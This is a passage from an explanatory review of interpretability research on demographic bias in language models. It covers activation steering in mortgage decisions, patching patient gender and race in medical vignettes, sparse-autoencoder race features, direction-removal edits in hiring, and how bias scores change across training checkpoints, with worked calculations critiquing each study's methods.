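A rough calculation shows that normalisation could reduce the difference from 1,200 to 8. If 1,200 is 1% of the state's length, the state is about 120,000 long. Gemma-3-12B's vectors have 3,840 entries, so without the learned scales, normalisation would reduce the state's length to √3,840, or about 62, and a 1% difference to about 0.6. Learned scales that multiply the entries by about 13 would bring the difference to 8. The cosine similarity of the paired states also dips slightly at the last layer. If that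 layer were removing the racial difference, one would expect the states' directions to become more similar.

The length of the final difference also doesn't determine whether it affects the decision. Let w(A) and w(B) be the model's stored vectors for the two answers. Then:

average gap in margin = ( w(A) − w(B) ) · μ(last layer)

Equal margins only require this product to be close to zero, which happens when μ is nearly perpendicular to w(A) − w(B). A perpendicular difference of length 1,200 would not change the decision, but a difference of length 8 along w(A) − w(B) could shift the margin considerably. So shrinking the difference is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment.

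### Adding the difference to an application

Tripathy and Buckmann then tested whether the difference could change decisions. They added a multiple of it to the residual stream:

steered state = h(l) + d × α × μ(l)

Here d is +1 for a push towards the Black-associated names and −1 for a push towards the White-associated ones. The strength α ranged from 0 to 40. The test used 100 pairs of applications, and the model had originally approved 32 of those with White-associated names and 31 of those with Black-associated names.

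For the 32 approved applications with White-associated names, a push towards the Black-associated names had the largest effect in layers 18 to 24. At a strength of 40, it turned almost all the approvals into denials. The same push had little effect in the early and late layers.

A weak effect in the late layers follows almost directly from equal treatment, although Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model has learned to ignore the signal by then. Near the output, adding α copies of μ changes the average margin by roughly α times the existing gap between the groups, so if that gap is zero, the change is roughly zero even with 40 copies.

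To test whether the differences in the late layers were just noise, the researchers took the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24, where the model was sensitive, a method they call cross-layer steering. The vector from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into denials at a strength (α) of only 10. At equal α, the vectors from layers 44 and 46 worked better than layer 24's own. The researchers conclude that the model continues to amplify a signal relevant to the decision.

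However, the same α can give a larger push at one layer than at another. Suppose that states are four times as long at layer 46 as at layer 24, and that the difference vector is 1% as long as the state at both layers. The vector is then four times as long at layer 46, so 10 copies of it give as large a push as 40 copies of layer 24's vector. This difference in length alone could explain the result.

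Some effect was also likely because the residual stream is a running sum:

μ(46) = μ(24) + everything that layers 25 to 46 added to the difference

Adding the late vector at layer 24 therefore also adds layer 24's own vector, which already worked there. The combination might flip decisions even if the remainder, μ(46) − μ(24), is irrelevant. Adding only this remainder, at a matched length, would test whether the later layers contribute anything.

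### Names from the same group

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann paired two White-associated names or two Black-associated names. The average differences within these pairs were much smaller, and steering with them flipped far fewer approvals. They take this as evidence that the effect requires names from different racial groups, not just different names or tokens.

The averages would be small even if the model reacted strongly to every name, because the differences cancel if half the pairs compare Anne with Emily and the other half compare Emily with Anne. Multiplying a smaller vector by the same α also produces a weaker intervention. A fairer comparison would give all the vectors the same length and include random directions.

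The control shows that the model's states differ systematically between the two groups of names, but the difference may not be purely racial. If the names in one group are rarer or split into more tokens, that would also produce a consistent difference between the groups and largely average out within each.

### Two paths that cancel

If the racial signal can change decisions, there has to be a reason why approval rates are equal. One possibility is that the name affects the decision along two paths with opposite effects. Take the state at the last position after layer 24 as the mediator, and suppose that an application with a White-associated name has a margin of 1.0:

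- Copying in the state from the paired application lowers the margin to 0.6, so the indirect effect is −0.4.
- Changing the name but keeping the original state raises the margin to 1.4, so the direct effect is +0.4.
- Changing the name without any intervention leaves the margin at 1.0, so the total effect is 0.

The direct effect could arise if attention heads after layer 24 attended to the name again and shifted the decision the other way. An audit of approval rates would find no racial gap, although the name influenced every decision through both paths. Anything that weakened only one path would produce a gap.

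Statisticians call this inconsistent mediation, or suppression. *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown* reports an example in which a trait of the parents had a direct effect of −0.18 on a measure of their children's emotions and an indirect effect of +0.20, for a total of only 0.02. *The complex relationship between the digital divide, social capital, and mental health* gives the same explanation for the lack of a significant total effect among older adults. Tripathy and Buckmann also write about suppression, but they mean that a model retains information about race and learns not to act on it, which wouldn't require two opposing paths.

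Approval rates would also be equal if the direct and indirect effects were both zero. The model may represent the name because it represents most of the prompt, but not use it for this decision. Copying the layer 24 state from one application in a pair into the other and measuring the margin would distinguish this from cancellation. Steering with large multiples of the average difference doesn't distinguish the two.

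### What a signal can do and what it does

An indirect effect depends on the value the mediator takes under the counterfactual prompt, so its closest equivalent in steering is a strength of α = 1, which adds the average difference once. The smallest nonzero strength Tripathy and Buckmann tried was 5. At layer 24, where the average difference is about 1% of the state, a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40% as long as the state itself, a much larger change than changing the name on an ordinary application produces.

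A push that large can activate parts of the model that names never reach. Suppose that a unit lowers the margin by

0.1 × max(0, x − 10)

where x is the strength of the signal. If changing the name raises x from 0 to 1, the unit stays off and the name has no effect. Steering that raises x to 40 lowers the margin by 3, enough to turn many approvals into denials. The signal can change the decision, but it never does so in normal use.

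Even a single copy of an average difference can have this problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small network that separates two classes, A and B. One of its units computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

and outputs zero for every natural example of either class. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to one example of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now classifies the example as A, and it does so only because of a unit that no real example of A activates. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention on language models produced states outside the natural range, though this doesn't necessarily make the conclusions of those studies wrong.

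In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested natural and exaggerated pushes directly. They gave a Qwen model examples of turning verbs into the past tense and a Llama model examples of translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then steered the models to restore the right behaviour. As a reference, they measured how much the right answer gained when they copied in the states from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later layers.

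| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, share of reference gain | Llama, share of reference gain |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Same direction at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Actual state from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. The direction mattered in Llama, where other vectors of the same length had little effect or the opposite one. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well as the intended one, including a steering vector made for a different task. The results show that an effective steering vector need not reproduce anything the model does by itself, but Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model, so steering may not always work this way.

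The mortgage result might still reflect a path that the model uses. If an application has a margin of 2 and each copy of the difference lowers it by 0.05, it takes 40 copies to reach the threshold. A single copy would change few decisions, so the audit would find equal approval rates even if nothing cancelled its effect. Testing α = 1 and recording the change in the margin as well as any changed decisions would help to distinguish this small, steady influence from that of a unit that responds only to a large change.

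Researchers can also check how far an intervention moves a model from its usual states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the changes that steering and patching caused in Gemma 3 with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. Interventions at a neighboring token position caused shifts about as large but affected the model's stated confidence very differently, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation for the effects. The mortgage study has no comparable test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) goes further and argues that steering can help control a network, but that finding out how the network reasons requires swapping in values from other real inputs.

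### The four steering conditions

Tripathy and Buckmann describe the hidden bias as asymmetric, because pushing approved applicants with White-associated names towards the Black-associated ones changed far more decisions than the reverse. The table compares their results in four conditions with those expected if the Black-associated direction lowered everyone's margin and the White-associated direction raised it.

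| Names and original decision | Direction added | Expected flips | Reported flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated, approved | Black-associated | many | almost all at strength 40 |
| Black-associated, approved | White-associated | few | unclear |
| White-associated, denied | Black-associated | few | few |
| Black-associated, denied | White-associated | many | few |

Tripathy and Buckmann expected a symmetric model to have similar flip rates in the first two conditions, and similar rates in the last two. But if a direction has a consistent effect, reversing it should have the opposite effect, and a push that raises an approved applicant's margin leaves the applicant approved. Similar flip rates in the first two conditions would instead suggest that any large push makes the model answer "deny".

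That makes the second condition an important check on whether steering simply damages the model. However, the written results describe denied applicants with Black-associated names twice and never mention the approved ones. One of the two descriptions was probably meant for the second condition. If so, few of those approvals flipped, which would be evidence against general damage.

Only the last result in the table clearly departs from a consistent effect, and the applicants' starting margins could explain it. The test applications include very low credit scores, for which the model's average margin is well into denial. If steering shifts margins by 3 in either direction, an approved applicant at +2 can change to a denial, but a denied applicant at −6 stays denied. The flip rates would then differ even though the shifts were the same size. Prakash and Lee's count of reversed pronouns has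 the same weakness. Comparing shifts in the margin, or using only applicants close to the threshold, would show whether the signal itself is asymmetric.

### Other models

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the main tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models treated the two groups equally, and in both, the average difference between the paired states grew over the layers. The steering results varied more. In Qwen, the later layers were the sensitive ones, and steering changed decisions mainly for applicants with Black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma.

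The two models could have the same association despite the reversal. If the changed decisions in Qwen were mainly denials that became approvals, the White-associated direction raised the margin there, just as the Black-associated direction lowered it in Gemma. Both models would then link White-associated names with approval, and the applicants' starting margins could explain the reversal. If the changed decisions were mainly approvals that became denials, Qwen would instead link White-associated names with denial.

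Llama produced no reliable flips. In the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 50%, so the model was more likely to write something else. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect that this is related to the model's size. The result is also consistent with steering having disrupted the model. Forcing a choice between two letters can be misleading because it always yields a decision, even when the model no longer responds sensibly to the application.

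The researchers attribute the equal decisions to instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. A comparison with the raw version of Gemma can't confirm this, because that version approved every application regardless of credit score. It also took little to turn Gemma's equal treatment into approval rates that differed by race.

Tripathy and Buckmann also found no recognisable sparse features corresponding to the racial signal in the four layers they searched. They suggest that the signal is spread over many features or that their dictionaries, with about 16,000 features each, are too small.

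Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require AI vendors to show that adding demographic differences at critical layers doesn't systematically change decisions. The result would depend heavily on how much the test allows those differences to be scaled up. At 40 times the average difference, a model that never uses race could fail. Copying the actual state from the paired application, one layer at a time, would avoid the need to choose a strength and would measure the effect of a change the name really produces.

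## Patient descriptions and job applications: locating and removing demographic information

In the mortgage study, decisions hardly depended on the applicant's name, but in medicine models give different answers for different groups, and some of the differences are correct. About 76% of Americans with multiple sclerosis are women, so a model that invents patients with the disease should mostly describe women. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* that GPT-4 exaggerates the share of women, describing a woman 96% of the time.

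Other differences have no medical basis. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions with the same clinical facts. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that such comparisons show the demographic change caused the different answer, but not why the model responded to it.

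### Patching a patient's gender

Ahsan and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. They asked it for vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients with a given condition. The patient was a woman in 94% of the vignettes about multiple sclerosis and 98% of those about sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. About 64% of real sarcoidosis patients are women.

To find where the model represents gender, they saved one layer's MLP output at "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and patched it into the same layer at one token position of the vignette request. With p as the original probability of "Male" and p* as the probability after the patch, they calculated

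rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

If the patch raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.5, because 0.53 is halfway between 0.06 and 1. Across six conditions that the model associates with women, the effect was concentrated in layer 18 at the last token of the condition's name, the first position where the model has access to the whole name.

Copying the saved output unchanged had little effect in OLMo-7B, but when the researchers multiplied it by 2 or more, every vignette described a man. The table shows the share of male patients in three other models.

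| Model and condition | Before | Patch at natural size | Patch scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple sclerosis | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sarcoidosis | 6% | 19% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B, multiple sclerosis | 2% | 83% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B, sarcoidosis | 7% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 2 32B, multiple sclerosis | 10% | 96% | 96% |

The results for Gemma and the larger OLMo are the strongest, because a scaled-up patch can have effects that no natural input produces. The text also stayed fluent. In OLMo-7B, average perplexity remained below 4 at every scale, compared with 15.5 for a vignette that a faulty patch had garbled.

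However, the saved output comes from the word "Male", so the experiment shows that later layers respond to a gender signal at the name of the disease, but not that the model's own preference for women arises there. A more direct test would be to replace the layer's output with its average at that position and check whether the share of women falls.

In another experiment, Ahsan and colleagues took the saved output from a request for a vignette about prostate cancer, so the two prompts differed only in the condition. After scaling, this patch also made every patient male. In an earlier version of the study, they applied the patch to the occupation prompts of Vig and colleagues. They chose the scale on 20 sentences for which OLMo-7B had produced a female pronoun, and the patch then switched the gender in 25 of 26 others. The model therefore seems to represent the gender implied by a disease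 in much the same way as the gender implied by a job.

The patches also changed clinical judgments. Ahsan and colleagues gave the model hospital notes about patients with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. In one example, the model reported after the male patch that nothing directly indicated a risk, but after the female patch it cited the patient's anxiety, alcohol withdrawal and eviction as signs of risk. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so a gender effect isn't necessarily an error, but here the model also described the same kind of history differently depending on the patch.

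### Race takes more layers

For race, the researchers used sarcoidosis, for which OLMo-7B mostly describes Black patients, and hepatitis B, for which it mostly describes Asian patients. They tried to change the patient to each of three other racial groups. Patching had an effect in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer was usually not enough. In OLMo-7B, patching a window that extended five layers to either side worked best. The figures below are for the other models and show the share of vignettes with the intended race, averaged over the three target groups.

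| Model and condition | One layer | One layer, scaled up | Several neighboring layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hepatitis B | 16% | 66% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B, sarcoidosis | 23% | 24% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 32B, hepatitis B | 26% | 24% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 32B, sarcoidosis | 6% | 8% | 76% |

Ahsan and colleagues conclude that these models represent race in a more distributed way than gender. That is plausible, but the race test is also harder to pass. The experiment includes only two genders, so any patch that makes "female" unlikely produces a male patient. A patch that makes "Asian" unlikely might produce a White patient when the target was Hispanic, which counts as a failure. Measuring how often the original race disappears would make the two results easier to compare.

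Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, also found race spread over many parts of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their data included sentences from real clinical notes that either stated the patient's race or only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. They trained probes on the final layer and compared the probes' directions with the models' stored word vectors. For Black patients in Llama, the direction learned from explicit statements matched words such as "African", while the one learned from hints matched "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For White patients, the direction learned from hints matched "Russia" and "Moscow". An edit based on explicit racial terms might therefore miss some clues in a real note.

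Hu and colleagues then selected neurons whose output vectors pointed in these directions and reversed their contributions by multiplying positive activations by a negative number such as −5. Some biased predictions changed, but substantial bias remained. It could come from neurons in earlier layers, because they searched only the last four layers and the patches in OLMo-7B affected race much earlier.

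### A sparse feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for information about patients' race. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models and recorded each feature's maximum activation. A classifier then used these values to predict whether the patient was Black or White, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

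In both models, the most predictive feature was one for references to African Americans. When one Black and one White patient were picked at random, the feature was more active on the Black patient's summary 63% of the time in the 2-billion-parameter model and 72% of the time in the 9-billion-parameter model. It responded to words like "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). It also responded to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

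Existing labels for such features can mislead in medicine. The public description of one feature was "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it activated on mentions of heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels based on clinical text.

Ahsan and Wallace next increased the feature for Black patients while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for White patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. But they had chosen how much to increase the feature by testing on other notes, favoring amounts that produced many "yes" answers in fluent text. The results therefore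 show how much the feature can change the answers, but not how much a patient's race normally affects them.

Removing the feature worked well for vignettes. The table compares it with an instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

| Condition and model | Black patients, original | With instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
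| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

It hardly helped when the models assessed actual notes. Ahsan and Wallace wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and asked about the risk of one of these conditions. They also used scenarios in which every patient should receive pain medication. For the three conditions, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit was 0.15 to 0.51 higher for Black patients, which would raise a 50% probability of "yes" to between 54% and 62%. For pain medication, the smaller model favored Black patients by 0.17 and the larger one disfavored them by 0.20.

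Removing seven race-related features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one reduced the racial gap by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and had no effect on the other three tasks. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task, it overcorrected, making "yes" more likely for White patients.

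Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes, race is mixed up with clinical concepts. If so, removing it completely would also remove medical information. The intervention may also have been too narrow. By the middle layer, where they removed the features, attention may already have carried the effect of "African-American" to other positions, in a form that no race feature captures. Repeating the removal in five layers from the middle onward didn't help, but this didn't include the early layers.

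### Job applications with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success in hiring with a broader intervention. They gave models real IT résumés under different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In this simple setting, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

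They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, the gap reached 6 to 9 points. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when they also added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps were around 12 points.

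Every gap that appeared favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page was the cause, but deleting it made little difference. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, and none of its written explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. It raised the candidate's military background as a concern in both explanations, but gave it as a reason for rejection only in the second.

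The realistic prompts also made the models more selective, which can by itself widen the measured gap. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. When a model accepts almost everyone, few candidates are close enough to the threshold for a name to matter. If candidates' scores follow a logistic curve, a small shift in score changes the acceptance rate p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.11 in the simple setting and 0.24 in the realistic one. The same preference would then produce a gap about twice as large, 4 points instead of 2. The actual gap was 11 points, so the added details probably strengthened the preference as well.

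### Removing a direction step by step

Steering in the mortgage study added a racial difference to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks instead fixed the activations at a neutral value along a race direction and a gender direction. A simplified example for race uses an activation with only two entries.

1. Average the activations for each group. Say the averages are (4, 5) for White-associated names and (1, 1) for Black-associated names.
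2. Subtract one from the other to get (3, 4), then divide by its length, 5. The race direction is u = (0.6, 0.8).
3. Project both averages onto u by multiplying entry by entry and adding the results. This gives 6.4 and 1.4, and the neutral value b is the midpoint, 3.9.
4. Project each new activation v onto u and replace that component with b:

edited v = v − (v · u − b) u

Let a candidate with a White-associated name have the activation (5, 2). Its projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, which is 0.7 too high, so the edit gives

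(5, 2) − 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.58, 1.44)

If the other name shifts the activation by exactly the average difference, the same résumé has the activation (2, −2). Its projection is −0.4, and the edit adds 4.3 × (0.6, 0.8), which again gives (4.58, 1.44). Later layers therefore receive the same activation for both versions. The edit doesn't change the component perpendicular to u.

Setting the component to zero would also make the versions identical, at (2.24, −1.68). But zero is well below both group averages, so this is a larger and less natural change. In early tests, setting it to zero left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

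Before fixing the length of the difference in step 2, Karvonen and Marks also divided each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries that vary widely across all inputs count for less. This reduced the damage to Gemma 3, but it also changes the direction of the difference. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the difference (3, 4) becomes (3, 2), and u becomes about (0.83, 0.55). After the edit, the two versions of the résumé still differ by (−0.92, 1.38), a third of the original distance. A single edit may therefore leave some of the racial difference, but the researchers repeated the edit at every layer and token position, with a separate direction for each layer.

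Any remaining gap in interview rates is a controlled direct effect, because the edit gives the mediator the same value for everyone.

### How much bias and ability the edit removed

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The prompts still contained the instructions against bias, so this reduction was in addition to whatever the instructions achieved. The directions came from a separate set of short, artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, but they also worked on real résumés.

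The edits worked even on résumés without names. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, choosing either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favored candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this preference. The models probably inferred race from the college. A college can also suggest prestige or location, but an edit based on a direction estimated from racial differences in other texts is unlikely to remove an effect of prestige.

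The researchers measured lost ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also compared how many candidates each model accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
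| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Gemma 2 is the clearest success, because both scores hardly moved. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B. If an edit moves two groups to a common rate between their original rates, the average changes by at most half the gap. Even a 12-point gap would allow a change of only 6 points, but this model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made it more lenient in general.

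The two studies differ in their tasks, their models and the number of layers they changed, so their results don't establish that editing directions works better than removing sparse features. Applying the hiring edit to the notes that Ahsan and Wallace used would allow a fairer comparison.

### When a diagnosis should depend on the patient's group

An employer has no reason to want a candidate's race to affect an interview decision, but a doctor often needs to know a patient's sex, since only men get prostate cancer and only women who are pregnant or have just given birth get preeclampsia. Even for diseases that anyone can have, ignoring sex can make a diagnosis worse.

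In a hypothetical clinic, 3 in 1,000 women and 1 in 1,000 men have a disease, and a set of symptoms is 100 times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. A woman with these symptoms has a 23% chance of having the disease, and a man has a 9% chance. A model that treats both as the average patient, with a starting risk of 2 in 1,000, gives each of them 17%, which is too low for the woman and too high for the man.

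Race is more difficult, because it is only a rough guide to ancestry and reflects differences in living conditions and medical care. Ahsan and Wallace warn against demographic parity, the requirement that a model give positive answers equally often for every group, because it can make a model ignore clinically relevant features associated with race. In their vignette experiment, they count a lower share of Black patients as better. For fibroids, which are more common among Black women, a lower share is better only until it matches the true share, and the study doesn't give a target.

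They argue that whether a model should use demographic information depends on the task. When a model looks for evidence of fibroids in one patient's history, it should rely on that history and not on how common fibroids are in the patient's group. A model that estimates risk before anyone has examined the patient might reasonably use both. An edit that applies to every layer and every prompt can't treat these cases differently. Removing selected features might, since Shan and Mueller sometimes reduced a bias without harming a model's ability to recognize demographic groups.

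None of these studies tested whether an edited model still uses sex or race correctly where they matter. Ahsan and colleagues checked the fluency of the text, and Karvonen and Marks checked performance on a general exam. The average exam score could hide errors on the few questions that depend on a patient's sex. A suitable test would use cases with known diagnoses and compare the model's accuracy for each group before and after the edit.

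*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compares accuracy in this way for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without changing anything inside them. The models diagnosed 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts led to ten significant differences between groups, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning led to none. Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of ten significant racial differences. With four racial groups, four or more would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models are worse for Black patients in particular. The result with step-by-step reasoning is encouraging, but in hiring, a similar improvement disappeared when the prompt asked for only the best candidates.

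## Training checkpoints: when bias pathways form and what later training changes

The hiring and medical studies edited finished models, so they can't show when in training a stereotype forms. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. It also compared the path of bias in several models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

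### The first few thousand steps

The main example is OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its pre-training on raw text took 1.9 million steps, each updating the weights on one batch. A shorter stage called mid-training followed, and then post-training. The bias score is the share of CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher log-probability per byte.

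| Checkpoint | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% | 52.3% |
| 10,000 steps | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% | 73.8% |
| 130,000 steps | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% | 75.4% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% | 75.4% |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% | 72.3% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% | 70.8% |

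Yahia and colleagues report that the sharpest rise came within the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pre-training. In their figures, nearly two thirds of the total increase happened in the first 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of pre-training.

The untrained model's score shows that tokenization affects the bias measure. A model with random weights gives almost every token the same probability, so the sentence with fewer tokens per byte counts as the preferred one. For religion, this effect alone produces a score of 20.7%. Part of the early rise could therefore be this effect fading as the model learns which words are likely. A final score of 43.2% for religion also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has an anti-stereotypical bias about religious groups.

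### Stereotypes and word counts

Better evidence that the models learn stereotypes early comes from looking at which sentence pairs they get wrong. One pair describes Italy as full of "lazy" people or of "diligent" people. Yahia and colleagues counted how often such words occur within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text, and converted the counts into pointwise mutual information (PMI):

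PMI(u, v) = log₂( P(u and v together) / ( P(u) × P(v) ) )

Suppose that "lazy" occurs 20,000 times in the sample and "diligent" 5,000 times, and that "Italy" has "lazy" nearby 320 times and "diligent" nearby 40 times. The frequency of "Italy" cancels out when one subtracts one PMI from the other:

difference = log₂( (320 / 20,000) / (40 / 5,000) ) = log₂( 0.016 / 0.008 ) = 1

"Lazy" appears near "Italy" eight times as often as "diligent" does, but it is also four times as common in general, so its association with "Italy" is only twice as strong. (The researchers also add 1 to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, which hardly matters here.)

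They then tested whether models preferred the stereotype more often in pairs with larger PMI differences, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no such correlation, but from step 2,000 onward it was consistently positive in both OLMo 2 1B and an older model, Pythia 1B. At step 2,000, OLMo was still very poor at predicting text. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 700 equally likely words, compared with about five at the end of pre-training. So the models seem to pick up associations between words well before they can write fluently.

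Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, found a similar link for occupations. In a sample of the text used to train an earlier OLMo model, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. The share of women in the texts the raw model generated followed the share in the training text and was slightly lower overall.

Both results are correlations. Stereotyped word pairs may co-occur with other patterns in the text that the model also learns, so a direct test would have to change the word pairs and retrain the model.

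### Ten seeds and 25 data recipes

Some developers have trained the same model many times with small changes, which allows a rough version of that test. Yahia and colleagues first compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. The final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

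The researchers conclude that the seed has a large effect on certain biases, but the wide range for physical appearance probably has more to do with the number of pairs, only 72, than with the stereotype. If each pair's outcome were an independent toss of a coin weighted to match the observed average, the standard deviation across seeds would be 5.8 points for those 72 pairs and 1.2 points for the full set of 1,677, almost exactly what they found. For gender, the seeds agreed more closely than coin tosses would, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points instead of 2.8.

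Twenty-five models with a billion parameters, which differed only in their training text, scored from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. Because there was only one model per recipe, many of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from the effect of a different seed. For example, removing Reddit from the training text raised the overall CrowS-Pairs score by 0.1 points and lowered the overall StereoSet score by 0.6 points.

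Filtering with a classifier for educational text had a more consistent effect. All four models trained on filtered versions of a web dataset scored lower than the model trained on the unfiltered version, by 0.5 to 7.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.2 to 2.2 on StereoSet. The largest drop on CrowS-Pairs came from keeping only 3% of the documents. The models may have learned weaker stereotypes, or their training data may only have contained less of the informal language used in the test sentences.

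### Adding noise to the group word

To trace how a stereotype moves through a model, Yahia and colleagues used a form of activation patching that needs no counterfactual prompt. It compares a sentence with a damaged copy of itself:

1. In the clean run, save the model's internal states on both sentences of a StereoSet pair.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the starting vector of the group word, such as "Italy".
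3. In the restored run, keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one layer and one token position.

In each run, they measured the model's preference as the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped sentence minus that of the anti-stereotyped one. The effect of a state is the share of the lost preference that it brings back:

share recovered = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

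For gender in OLMo 2 1B, the preference was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the state at the group word after the first layer raised the corrupted-run preference to about 0.212, so the share recovered was (0.212 − 0.145) / (0.241 − 0.145), or about 0.70.

This is an indirect effect divided by a total effect, but the total effect is broader than in the "nurse" and "man" example because noise removes all information about the word. A restored state can therefore recover part of the preference by bringing back the information that "Italy" is a country, even if the state carries no stereotype about Italians.

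In the OLMo example, the noise also removed only 40% of the preference. Across the models and types of bias, it removed between 29% and 85%. The noise may have left some information about the group in place. Also, much of the preference may never have depended on the group, because a word like "lazy" may be more likely than "diligent" in many sentences.

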